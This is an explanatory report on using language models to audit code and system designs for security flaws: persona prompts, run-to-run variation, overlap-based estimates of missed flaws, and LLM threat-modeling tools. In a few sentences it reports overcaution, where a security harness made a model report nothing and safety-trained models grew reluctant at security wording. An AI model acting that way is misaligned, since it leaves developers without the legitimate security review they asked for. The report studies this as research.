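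Prompts with worked examples did much better, up to 43 out of 48 for GPT-4. Two pairs of these prompts differ mainly in whether they assign a role. Across both pairs, the five models got a total of 310 answers right with the role and 307 without it. The security-expert prompt that worked best for chat-bison also contained worked examples. With the role alone, chat-bison scored 22, the same as without it.

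The paper reports that role prompts did slightly better than others, with a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence by the usual standard. The comparison used the best prompt of each kind, and these differed in more than the role. The paper's explanation is that a role grounds the model's knowledge and keeps it from making things up, but this is a guess that the matched pairs don't support.

A second early result, from *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, has a similar problem. The basic prompt asked whether a program was "buggy" and didn't mention security, while the role was meant to remind ChatGPT that its job was to detect vulnerabilities. The gain of about 5% on Java programs may therefore come from a clearer question.

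*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used more realistic material, 534 files from the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt in which human reviewers had flagged security defects. One prompt added both a role and the project's name by asking the model to act as a code reviewer for that project. Another had no role but listed ten broad categories from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers ran each prompt three times and judged by hand whether the response at least partly identified the defect the reviewer had flagged.

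| Responses that identified the defect | Basic prompt | Reviewer role and project name | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

GPT-4 did better with the list but not with the role. Of these three prompts, the basic one worked best for DeepSeek-R1. Yu and colleagues suggest that some models already understand the task, so a persona only adds complexity.

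With the role, DeepSeek-R1 less often gave a useless answer such as "no defects", but the share of its responses that missed the defect and only pointed to other possible ones rose from about 55% to 65%. Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm whether those other defects were real. So the role seems to have made DeepSeek-R1 report more possible defects without finding more of those the human reviewers had found, as we would expect from the grading experiments. But GPT-4's results changed in the opposite direction, so this effect isn't general.

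### Newer prompts still change several things

There still seems to be no test of current models that varies only a security role and scores the result against known flaws. *MulVul* (2026) shows why it is hard to judge the role's effect from published prompts. In its method, one model rewrites the prompt while another tries it out. The rewriting changed "security expert" to "senior security analyst", but it also added definitions of the flaw categories and rules for when to call code harmless. Any improvement reflects all these changes together, and both versions include a role, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding one.

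*Beyond Refusal* (2026) varied the wording around a task instead of the role. It compared ordinary Gemma and Qwen models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model did the same vulnerability tasks under three wordings: a neutral review, an authorised review and explicit cybersecurity terms. Security wording generally shifted results in favour of the altered copies, though the overall differences were mostly small, such as 58.4% against 57.2% for Gemma on detecting flaws. If words about hacking make a safety-trained model slightly more reluctant, a "red-teamer" role might too, but the experiment didn't include one. Vercel reports that refusals are not a problem with DeepSec's prompt on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without comparing it to a prompt that has no role.

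More elaborate security harnesses don't reliably help either. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents review 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. With the same underlying model, OpenAI's Codex Security plugin covered 8.3 percentage points less than the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it sometimes reported nothing, which suggests that a security harness can make a model too cautious. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised coverage by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings to read.

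Yang and colleagues also found that in 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it reported something in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. If a persona works by directing attention, it may help little with these misses, because the agent is already looking at the right file and needs a better diagnosis. But a code change is a small area to search, and finding the right place is probably a larger part of the work in a whole program or a long design document.

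### What the re-check throws away

DeepSec's re-check reduces the number of false findings that people have to read. Its prompt has the model restate each claim, trace the data through the code and construct a concrete attack, and includes a warning that models tend to find bugs that aren't there. The model only reads the source code and doesn't run it, so it can make a mistake about the program in the first session and repeat it in the re-check.

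The re-check also discards real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined 1,350 findings that 12 of the models had not kept. The models had recorded no verdict on 118 of them. Of the 1,232 they had explicitly rejected, later review found 680 real, 541 false and 11 uncertain.

Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings that the model had kept elsewhere in the same run, so that figure overstates how often the models were wrong. If each root cause is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 confirmed results and lost 455, about 10% of the total. These counts include ordinary bugs, and a flaw found in several runs counts once for each run. The rejected findings also included 27 real defects that were not yet on the study's list.

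Models differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of the real flaws and bugs it had found, while the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. Their false-report rates for security flaws were almost the same, at 5.9% and 5.5%, so that rate alone doesn't show how many real findings a model discards.

The re-check may also have hidden some of the difference between the short and long prompts. The 12 models in this analysis include none of the four that ran with both prompts, so those four models' losses under each prompt are unknown. A team with enough time to read the rejected findings could keep them as a second, lower-priority list instead of deleting them.

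### How much of the total one audit finds

The benchmark ran all 24 combinations of model and software with the long prompt. Of the 776 defects confirmed, 265 were security flaws. These are some of the results per run:

| Model | Confirmed security flaws | Share of the 265 | False-report rate | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 46% | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 40% | 10.6% | $0.11 |
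| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 36% | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 29% | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 26% | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 50.0 | 19% | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 8% | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Of the 24 combinations, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest false-report rate and MiniMax-M3 had the highest. Vercel estimates that 10–20% of DeepSec's findings are false, and 13 of the combinations had a rate of 20% or lower. The comparison between models is rough, because they ran in different software with different settings for how long to reason. Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than Opus 5, with fewer false reports, at less than a tenth of the cost per flaw.

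The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%) over its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model, so leaving out almost any model could mean missing some. The models also tended to find different kinds of flaw. The largest groups overall were ways around the gateway's own policy rules (68 flaws) and server-side request forgery (55). This mix reflects what Conduit does. An audit of a payroll system or a phone app would find other kinds, and the models might rank differently.

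These percentages are upper limits because the 265 come from the audits' own findings. All the runs used the same prompt and initial scan, so they could all have missed the same issues. For example, if the pattern matching passed over a file, nothing directed any model to start there.

In *DeepsecBench*, Ubl and Dodds (2026) give a second estimate for the same harness, using a list of flaws that doesn't depend on pooling the tested models' findings. They took a version of a program from just before its developers fixed many vulnerabilities, and used 231 findings in 50 files that people had judged to be real. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, had a precision of 96.3% and found 30.7% of the list. Of the 25 combinations of model and setting, 20 found less than 20%. Ubl and Dodds work for Vercel and keep the program secret so that nobody can train a model on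 the answers, which also prevents outsiders from checking the list. Still, in both studies, even the best model missed more than half of the known flaws in a single run, and a report with almost no false findings can still omit most of the flaws.

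## The same code audited repeatedly and by different models

A second audit of the same code usually reports something the first one missed, even with the same model and prompt. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 found 46% of the known security flaws in an average run but 60.4% in two runs combined. Other experiments have measured how much audits differ, and statisticians can use those differences to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

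### A hundred runs of one prompt

The security researcher Sean Heelan reported an early measurement in May 2025, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of code, enough to work out the flaw, and ran the same prompt 100 times.

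o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts the other 28 reports as false positives (the three figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 never did. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs. But one of the other reports described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, the one in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

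Current models are far stronger, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding a flaw, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and it takes 28 runs to reach 90%. At o3's rate of false reports, those 28 runs would also produce about eight of them. If the chance per run is 1%, reaching 90% takes 230 runs.

Heelan's prompt told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. He called his system prompt speculative and compared it to "saying a prayer", since he hadn't run enough tests to know whether it helped. If a better prompt raised the success rate from 8% to 16%, an experimenter would need about 260 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A developer who tries a plain prompt once, then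 adds a persona and gets a new finding, therefore has almost no evidence that the persona helped.

### Repeated runs with newer models

Newer models can be very consistent on obvious flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk's own code scanner. Of the 158 matches with Snyk's list, counted separately for each configuration, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings the models reported that were not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

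The scoring exaggerates this contrast. To match Snyk's list, a model only had to name the right type of vulnerability, but an extra finding counted as repeated only if the file and line also matched. A model that reported the same extra problem on a different line in another run would look inconsistent.

Sometimes a model's ranking of its findings varies between attempts. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which five models each had eight attempts at finding known flaws. For a flaw in the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system, Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function in all eight attempts on the full file, but made it the main finding in only one.

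The differences are bigger on large codebases. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that a single run of the company's audit prompt found only about half the bugs that several runs found, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. Cloudflare gives no figure for coverage, but it tracks whether new runs keep finding new bugs, and they do. The security training company PentesterLab (2026) argues that this variation can be an advantage in vulnerability research. It does help with finding bugs, but someone also has to check everything the extra runs report.

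### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model searched three widely used open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, with the same harness. According to the press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models produced 446 raw findings. Echo then merged repeated reports and removed false positives, documented behavior and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, as Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains. This left 121 distinct issues:

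| Models that reported the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 83% |
| Two | 20 | 17% |
| All three | 1 | 1% |

One issue that only Mythos reported was a way to crash a service with 512 bytes of input. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith (2026), for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol examined it for a different kind of attack.

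Each model ran only once per project, so the study can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. GLM-5.3 might have opened the right file on a second attempt. To tell the two apart, Echo would have had to run each model several times and check whether runs of the same model overlap more than runs of different models.

The models also overrated severity. Smith reports that they rated 55 of the 121 issues (45%) High or Critical, but only 31 of those 55 (56%) kept such a rating after testing. Another 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work at all. GLM-5.3, one of the models being compared, wrote the proofs of concept for these tests, so a real flaw that it failed to exploit could count as false.

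Echo tested only those 55 issues this way, so the 121 are issues that survived filtering, and at least 13 of them failed when tested. If false findings are more likely than real ones to come from a single model, the models' findings overlap more on real flaws than the table suggests. Echo also has a commercial interest in the result because its product, Echo Frontier, uses several models to look for vulnerabilities.

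### Contrast Security's 5%

Contrast Security's *AppSec Overflow 2026* (August 2026) reports a similarly low figure, 5% agreement between three AI scanners on the same code. The company's earlier post, *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, describes the experiment, which used a 50,000-line Java application. A simple prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 36 findings, a group of specialized agents using the same model returned 8, and Anthropic's Claude Security, built on Claude Opus 4.7, returned 19. Of the 59 distinct findings, 42 came from only one scanner each and 3 (5%) came from all three.

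One scanner reported only eight findings, so at most eight could have been common to all three. Two of the scanners also shared a model, so the figure reflects the harnesses as much as the models. The counts are also inconsistent, because the three lists have 63 entries in total but the published overlaps would require 79. Some of the numbers must come from different runs or a different way of counting.

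Contrast also tested how consistent scanners' findings are from run to run. Over three runs of the simple prompt, 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared every time. With an Opus model, 7 of about 28 did (25%). Much of the difference between the three scanners' findings could therefore be variation between runs.

Contrast's estimate of the labor involved is useful for anyone planning repeated audits, though the company sells tools that monitor running applications and so benefits if AI scans of source code look unreliable. A simple scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding and $72 an hour, triage would cost about $128,000. Each further run adds to that cost unless someone removes the duplicates first.

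Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, reports a smaller test in *AI Experiment Notes*. Three generally available models each audited the same program once. They reported 15, 13 and 13 issues, and the lists didn't fully match. The institute gives no overlap figure, but it notes that the model with 15 had split similar problems into separate findings by location. The measured overlap between two audits depends partly on how each model groups its findings. If one model reports a missing permission check once and another reports it for each of five pages, an evaluator could count one shared finding or four disagreements.

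### Estimating the unfound flaws from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If many fish in the second sample have tags, the first catch was probably a large share of the population. This method is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions software faults among its other uses.

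Suppose that one audit finds 30 real flaws, another finds 24, and 12 of them are the same. The second audit found 12 of the first audit's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 must be 40% of the total, so the total is 60. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of real flaws in each audit and *m* is the number they share. Together the audits found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 flaws, so an estimated 18 remain.

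The calculation assumes that the second audit is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first audit found it. The table shows, with invented numbers, two ways this assumption can fail.

| | Assumption holds | Both favor easy flaws | Auditors specialize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Found by first audit | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Found by second audit | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| In common | 12 | 12 | 3 |
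| Estimated total | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Estimated to remain | 18 | 18 | 189 |
| Actually remaining | 18 | 58 | 9 |

In the middle column, 60 flaws are easy and 40 are so hard that neither auditor can find them. The audit results are the same as they would be if the hard flaws didn't exist, so the estimate is too low. In the last column, one auditor is good at finding injection flaws and the other at finding missing permission checks. They rarely find the same flaw, so the formula gives a huge estimate of the flaws remaining, even though the two auditors together have found nearly all of them.

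Real audits show both errors. GLM-5.3's two runs on Conduit averaged 121 security flaws and found 160 between them, with 82 in common. The formula then gives a total of at most 179, but the full set of audits had already confirmed 265. On the largest application in the Snyk test, Claude Opus 4.6 at its "high" setting missed every path-traversal flaw on Snyk's list (these flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder), even though its results were perfectly stable over five runs, which would suggest that nothing was left to find.

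The opposite error probably occurs in a comparison of two commercial AI testing tools. Aikido reports that, on two web applications, its own tool found 49 verified vulnerabilities and its competitor XBOW found 31, with only 3 in common. The formula gives a total of about 506, of which the tools found 77. Carettoni and Trummer, who ran the test with Aikido's sponsorship, explain in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* that the tools had different access. They could give XBOW only one user account per application, while Aikido's tool had two, and they had to exclude some of one application's pages from XBOW's test. These differences made some flaws much harder for one tool to find than for the other, so 506 is probably far too high.

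Models also specialize. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran four models on two codebases. Its *Beyond Fable* reports that Claude was best at reasoning about architecture and GLM-5 at tracing data, while Gemma 4 was good at spotting patterns in individual lines. If models find the same easy flaws but differ on the rest, these two effects bias estimates based on overlap in opposite directions, and an evaluator can't tell from the overlap alone which effect is larger.

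The formula also works poorly when the reviewers' findings overlap only a little, and it divides by zero when they don't overlap at all. A standard correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids the division by zero by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 at the end. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, and gets an estimated total of 12. This implies that no defects remain to be found, but a reviewer who found nothing provides no information about what the other one missed.

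More elaborate versions, described in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), account for some flaws being harder to find than others and some reviewers being more skilled, but they need more data. For inspections by people, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. Four runs of one model are a poor substitute because they share the model's blind spots. No version can count flaws that none of the auditors could have found.

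All versions also require confirmed flaws. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which allows for unequal difficulty, estimates the number missed by three audits as

missed = *f*₁² ÷ (3 × *f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number of flaws that only one audit found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. With Echo's 100 and 20, it gives about 167 missed issues on top of the 121. But if half of the 100 were false, the estimate would fall to about 42. Most of the apparent backlog would come from false findings that no other model repeated.

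It is easier to estimate whether another run will produce anything new. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) bounds the chance of encountering an undiscovered defect using the share of encounters that involved defects seen only once. The 161 extra findings in the Snyk test appeared 355 times over the five runs, and 80 of them appeared only once. By the same reasoning, about 80 ÷ 355, or 23%, of the extra findings in a sixth run would be new, though this doesn't show whether they would be real.

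### Agreement, disagreement and clean reports

If different audits of the same code find mostly different flaws, that is a good reason to expect more flaws. If they find mostly the same ones, that is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because auditors that miss the same flaws will also agree.

Agreement across runs or models doesn't prove that a finding is real. In one of the Snyk applications, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in code that builds a database query from user input. The query goes to a mock function that only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real. Telling the two cases apart required reading the code. All three models reported eight of the findings in Echo's raw results, but filtering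 removed seven of those eight.

False findings can remain even after several models vote on them. Contrast Security had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 judge findings independently and then reach a consensus. Its engineers found that half of the findings that passed were false. Japan AISI suggests looking first at issues that several models report, which is a sensible order for triage as long as the team also reviews the rest.

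Discarding findings that only one model reports would be worse. In Echo's study, this would have removed 100 of the 121 issues, including the 512-byte crash. In Contrast's experiment, the two clearest real flaws, both involving missing permission checks, came from two of the three scanners, so a rule requiring all three to agree would have discarded them.

A clean report from one run can be very weak evidence that code is sound. Suppose a developer thinks some code has a 50% chance of containing a flaw like Heelan's. o3 reported no bug in 66% of runs on the flawed code. If it raised false alarms in 28% of runs on sound code, it would report no bug in the other 72%. A clean report would then lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 48%. Ten clean reports would lower it to about 30%, if the runs were independent. If a model had the same false-alarm rate but gave a clean report on flawed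 code only 10% of the time, one clean report would lower the probability from 50% to 12%. The value of a clean report therefore depends on how often the model misses this kind of flaw, which the developer rarely knows.

Clean reports from the strongest systems have also been wrong. In August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in it and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, then sent curl's security team 29 reports, and that within days the team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The clean reports may still have been a fair sign that few serious flaws were left, since people and models had already searched curl many times. A newly generated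 design has not had those earlier searches, so a clean first audit of it is weaker evidence.

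## Finding threats in a system design before the code exists

All the audits described so far were of existing code. A developer who has only a diagram and a description can still ask a model what is wrong with them, and the answer may be more useful at that stage, because changing a diagram takes much less work than rewriting a program. Security engineers call this kind of review threat modeling. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, summarize it as four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? A persona audit mainly answers the second question.

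### The diagram and the six kinds of threat

Threat modelers usually start by drawing a data flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities (people or systems outside the developer's control), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the small web service with a login and file uploads, the user is an external entity. The login and the part that handles files and records are processes, and the database and the upload folder are data stores. Five data flows connect them, counting each request and its reply as one.

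The modeler then goes through the diagram with a checklist. The best-known one is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. Each of STRIDE's six categories is the violation of a property the system should have (*TRACE*, 2026).

| Category | Property it violates | Example on the web service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with a stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes another user's records |
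| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes a shared file and denies it, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone reads another user's files |
| Denial of service | Availability | Huge uploads bring the service to a halt |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary user opens the administrator's page |

Not every category applies to every element. In the usual scheme, an external entity gets two categories, spoofing and repudiation, and a process gets all six. Data flows and data stores get three each: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The web service's diagram therefore has 2 + 12 + 6 + 15 = 35 combinations. A still modest system with one external entity, six processes, three data stores and 16 data flows has 95. *TRACE* lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good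 diagram and its failure to rank threats.

### How a model writes the list

Conventional software such as the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool derives threats from a fixed library. A language model can instead write threats for the particular system. One example is Auspex, a tool that Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Auspex*, built at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It works in steps:

1. The model turns an architecture diagram into a long description of the components, entry points, data flows and security boundaries.
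2. It condenses the description, then lists the system's key features and the components to examine.
3. The user picks a role, such as experienced threat modeler, cloud security analyst or network security analyst. The prompt for that role asks for threat scenarios.
4. Further prompts assign STRIDE categories to each scenario and record whether it endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability.

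Auspex's role prompts include working knowledge collected from the bank's own threat modelers. STRIDE GPT, a popular open-source tool, relies instead on a brief description of an expert and a task, according to Crossman and colleagues. In both designs, the later steps depend on how the model understands the system. If the model misreads an arrow in the diagram, it will look for threats to the wrong system. Auspex therefore lets the user inspect and correct the text after each step.

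Suppose that the web service keeps the upload folder and the database on one disk and takes no payments. A model might return these three threats, among many others:

- A user can fill the disk with uploads, after which the database can't save anyone's records. Give each user a quota, or put the folder on a separate disk.
- Attackers could exploit outdated software. Keep all components up to date.
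- An attacker could steal card numbers from the payment records. Encrypt them.

The threat to the disk is useful because it follows from a decision in this design that the developer can change. The warning about outdated software is true but would fit any system. The threat to the card numbers is false because the system has no card numbers.

Verreydt and colleagues propose that a useful threat description is actionable (it identifies the flaw and a remedy), motivated (it gives reasons why the threat matters) and instantiated (it fits the system at hand). In their examples from a face-recognition login, STRIDE GPT's output described how an attacker could use stolen feature vectors, the numbers that represent a face, to identify a user or to train a system to impersonate people. But one of the threats it listed was an instruction to log every login attempt, which is standard advice rather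 than a threat.

Models produce false threats partly because a design leaves so much out. *Threat Modeling with LLMs* (2026), a blog post about a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies invented context as the main problem with automatic tools. Its author built a pipeline in which one model interviews the developer, a second model checks whether the answers are detailed enough, and a person reviews the results. On one example application, the pipeline using Gemini 2.5 Pro had 46% precision and 86% coverage, compared with 14% and 43% for STRIDE GPT. The coverage figures are all multiples of one seventh, so the reference set probably had only seven general threats, and the author considers the sample too small to mean anything.

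The author also expects such interviews to become unnecessary because newer agents can answer their own questions by reading the code. That won't help with a design that has no code yet. The developer may be the only one who knows the answers, or may not have decided yet.

*ThreatForest* (2026), a system that generates diagrams of possible attacks, catches some invented details with a checking step that rejects any output referring to a component that doesn't exist. This step would remove the card numbers from the example, but not a false claim about a real component, such as that the database has no password.

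Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examines the output of a typical persona prompt, recommended by a technology journalist, that told the model to act as a "Senior Security Researcher" and write a threat model for a small program. Claude found several plausible flaws in the code, but its list of "assets at risk" mixed actual assets, such as the user database, with attack methods and consequences. The post calls the result a bad threat model that is just credible enough to convince a non-expert.

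Part of that criticism is that Claude started with assets and attackers instead of the four questions, which are Adam Shostack's own framework, and the post advertises a course on the subject. The complaint about the muddled list is stronger, because a reader can check it and because a developer can't easily tell from such a list what is missing. The post doesn't compare the answer with one from a plain prompt, so the expert role may not have caused these flaws.

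### ThreMoLIA and two deliberately vulnerable applications

Security instructors build applications with known flaws for students to attack. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two of these as reference sets in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 listed vulnerabilities, and VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in an AI customer-support feature.

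The researchers compared the Microsoft tool with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. ThreMoLIA retrieves material from threat catalogues and project documents, asks the model for threats and then has a model check them. Both tools received an architecture diagram and a data flow diagram, with descriptions, but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

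| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documentation results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
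| VulnBank | Microsoft | 35 of 63 | 56% |

The Microsoft tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities in the AI feature, which its STRIDE-based library was not designed for, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all 10. The AI feature accounts for only part of the difference between the tools. Of the other 53 vulnerabilities, the merged ThreMoLIA result covers 48 (91%), compared with 35 (66%) for the Microsoft tool.

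Because the true total is known here, the merged result can also be used to check the capture-recapture method. If merging simply combined the two lists, the results with some and with more documentation had 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 vulnerabilities in common. The formula then estimates a total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5, which would leave practically nothing to find, but five vulnerabilities were left. They were presumably hard for the tool to find under both conditions, and the formula underestimates the total when that happens.

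ThreMoLIA also had more attempts than the Microsoft tool. Adamov and colleagues ran each of its configurations three times and scored the aggregated results, but ran the Microsoft tool once per application. They acknowledge that merging three runs costs more than running the Microsoft tool once. Because audits vary so much between runs, a developer who runs a tool like ThreMoLIA only once will probably get somewhat worse results than those reported.

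The larger problem is that Adamov and colleagues' coverage measure doesn't penalize false positives. A model removes any threats from ThreMoLIA's output that it identifies as hallucinations. The researchers then treat every remaining threat that fits the chosen framework as valid, whether or not the application has a matching vulnerability, because they argue that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. They plan to report precision in a separate paper.

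The creators of deliberately vulnerable applications choose flaws that students ought to know, so a tool could also find many of them by listing common web application flaws, without any diagram. GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in training, and it could still recognize their designs even though Adamov and colleagues renamed them. To estimate how much of the coverage comes from reading the design, one could score the threats ThreMoLIA writes for a different banking application against VulnBank's vulnerabilities. If those threats covered 40 of the 63 vulnerabilities, most of ThreMoLIA's result would come from general knowledge.

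General knowledge is still useful to a developer who lacks it. A tool that can predict 46 of 63 flaws from a diagram would be a helpful source of requirements, even if it also predicts many that never occur. But these are only predictions, because a diagram can show that user input reaches the database but not whether the programmer will forget to separate that input from the commands. ThreMoLIA could produce the same list for a carefully programmed banking application with the same diagram, and few of the entries would describe actual flaws.

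### Threat lists from people as the yardstick

Mollaeefar, Raciti, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They collected 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two applications with biometric authentication, such as face recognition. They compared these with four baselines representing the work of novice and expert human threat modelers, rather than with known vulnerabilities. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but overall performance was low, and the tools were particularly bad at finding expert-level threats.

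This is close to the opposite of what people hope for from an expert persona. But the tools differed in several prompting techniques, including role prompting, worked examples and supplying background knowledge first, so the result doesn't show that personas fail. Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute the differences between tools about equally to the prompting approach and to the underlying models' reasoning ability, so the effect of the role alone is unknown.

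They matched threats automatically with sentence transformers, which convert each sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can then pair each generated threat with the closest human one. This makes it practical to score 56 threat models consistently, but two different threats can have similar wording. "An attacker steals the stored face data" and "an attacker replaces the stored face data" differ by one word, but the first is a loss of privacy and the second lets the attacker log in. The software may also miss a match when a generated threat is worded very differently from the expert's. These mistakes can raise or lower a score, so automatic matching alone doesn't explain why the tools did badly.

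The level of detail in the scoring can matter even more. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, tested six models on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud, together with the code that sets up the infrastructure. The designs are a good match for the generated designs that people ask models to audit, since engineers had produced them with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every prompt told the model to act as a cloud security engineering expert, so the experiment can't show what that instruction contributed. Security engineers wrote the reference threats and classified them under three frameworks. GPT-4.1 had the highest coverage under each one:

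| Framework | GPT-4.1's best coverage |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10, a list of common web application risks | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques | 49.9% |

Every row uses the same model and designs. STRIDE has only six categories, so a long list of threats will include most of them for almost any system. ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, and the model has to name the right ones. Covering 99% of threats may mean little more than that the model mentioned each kind, but a developer could easily take it to mean that the model misses one flaw in a hundred.

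Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's coverage on STRIDE from 60.9% to 78.8% but lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 56.8% to 32.3%.

### Experts who know the system

Crossman and colleagues gave Auspex the architecture diagrams of eight real banking systems and used it with GPT-4-Turbo to generate 28 to 35 threats for each. The expert who had previously modeled each system by hand, and so was best placed to recognize a false threat, then judged every threat generated for it.

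The experts called 85 of the 246 threats false positives, a precision of 65%. On an average system, the expert read 31 threats and rejected about 11, which is a tolerable amount of reading for one design, especially if the manual process takes weeks or months. The experts mostly agreed that Auspex improved their work when used alongside human expertise, but they had volunteered for the test and worked for the bank that built the tool.

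Each expert also rated whether the threat was realistic.

| Is the threat realistic? | Judged false | Not judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 66 | 7 |
| Neutral | 3 | 28 |
| Agree or strongly agree | 16 | 126 |

The experts judged only 126 threats, or 51%, to be both realistic and not false positives. They rated another 16 as realistic but also called them false positives. Perhaps these attacks are plausible in general but the bank already prevents them, or the experts understood the two questions differently. Each system had only one expert, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

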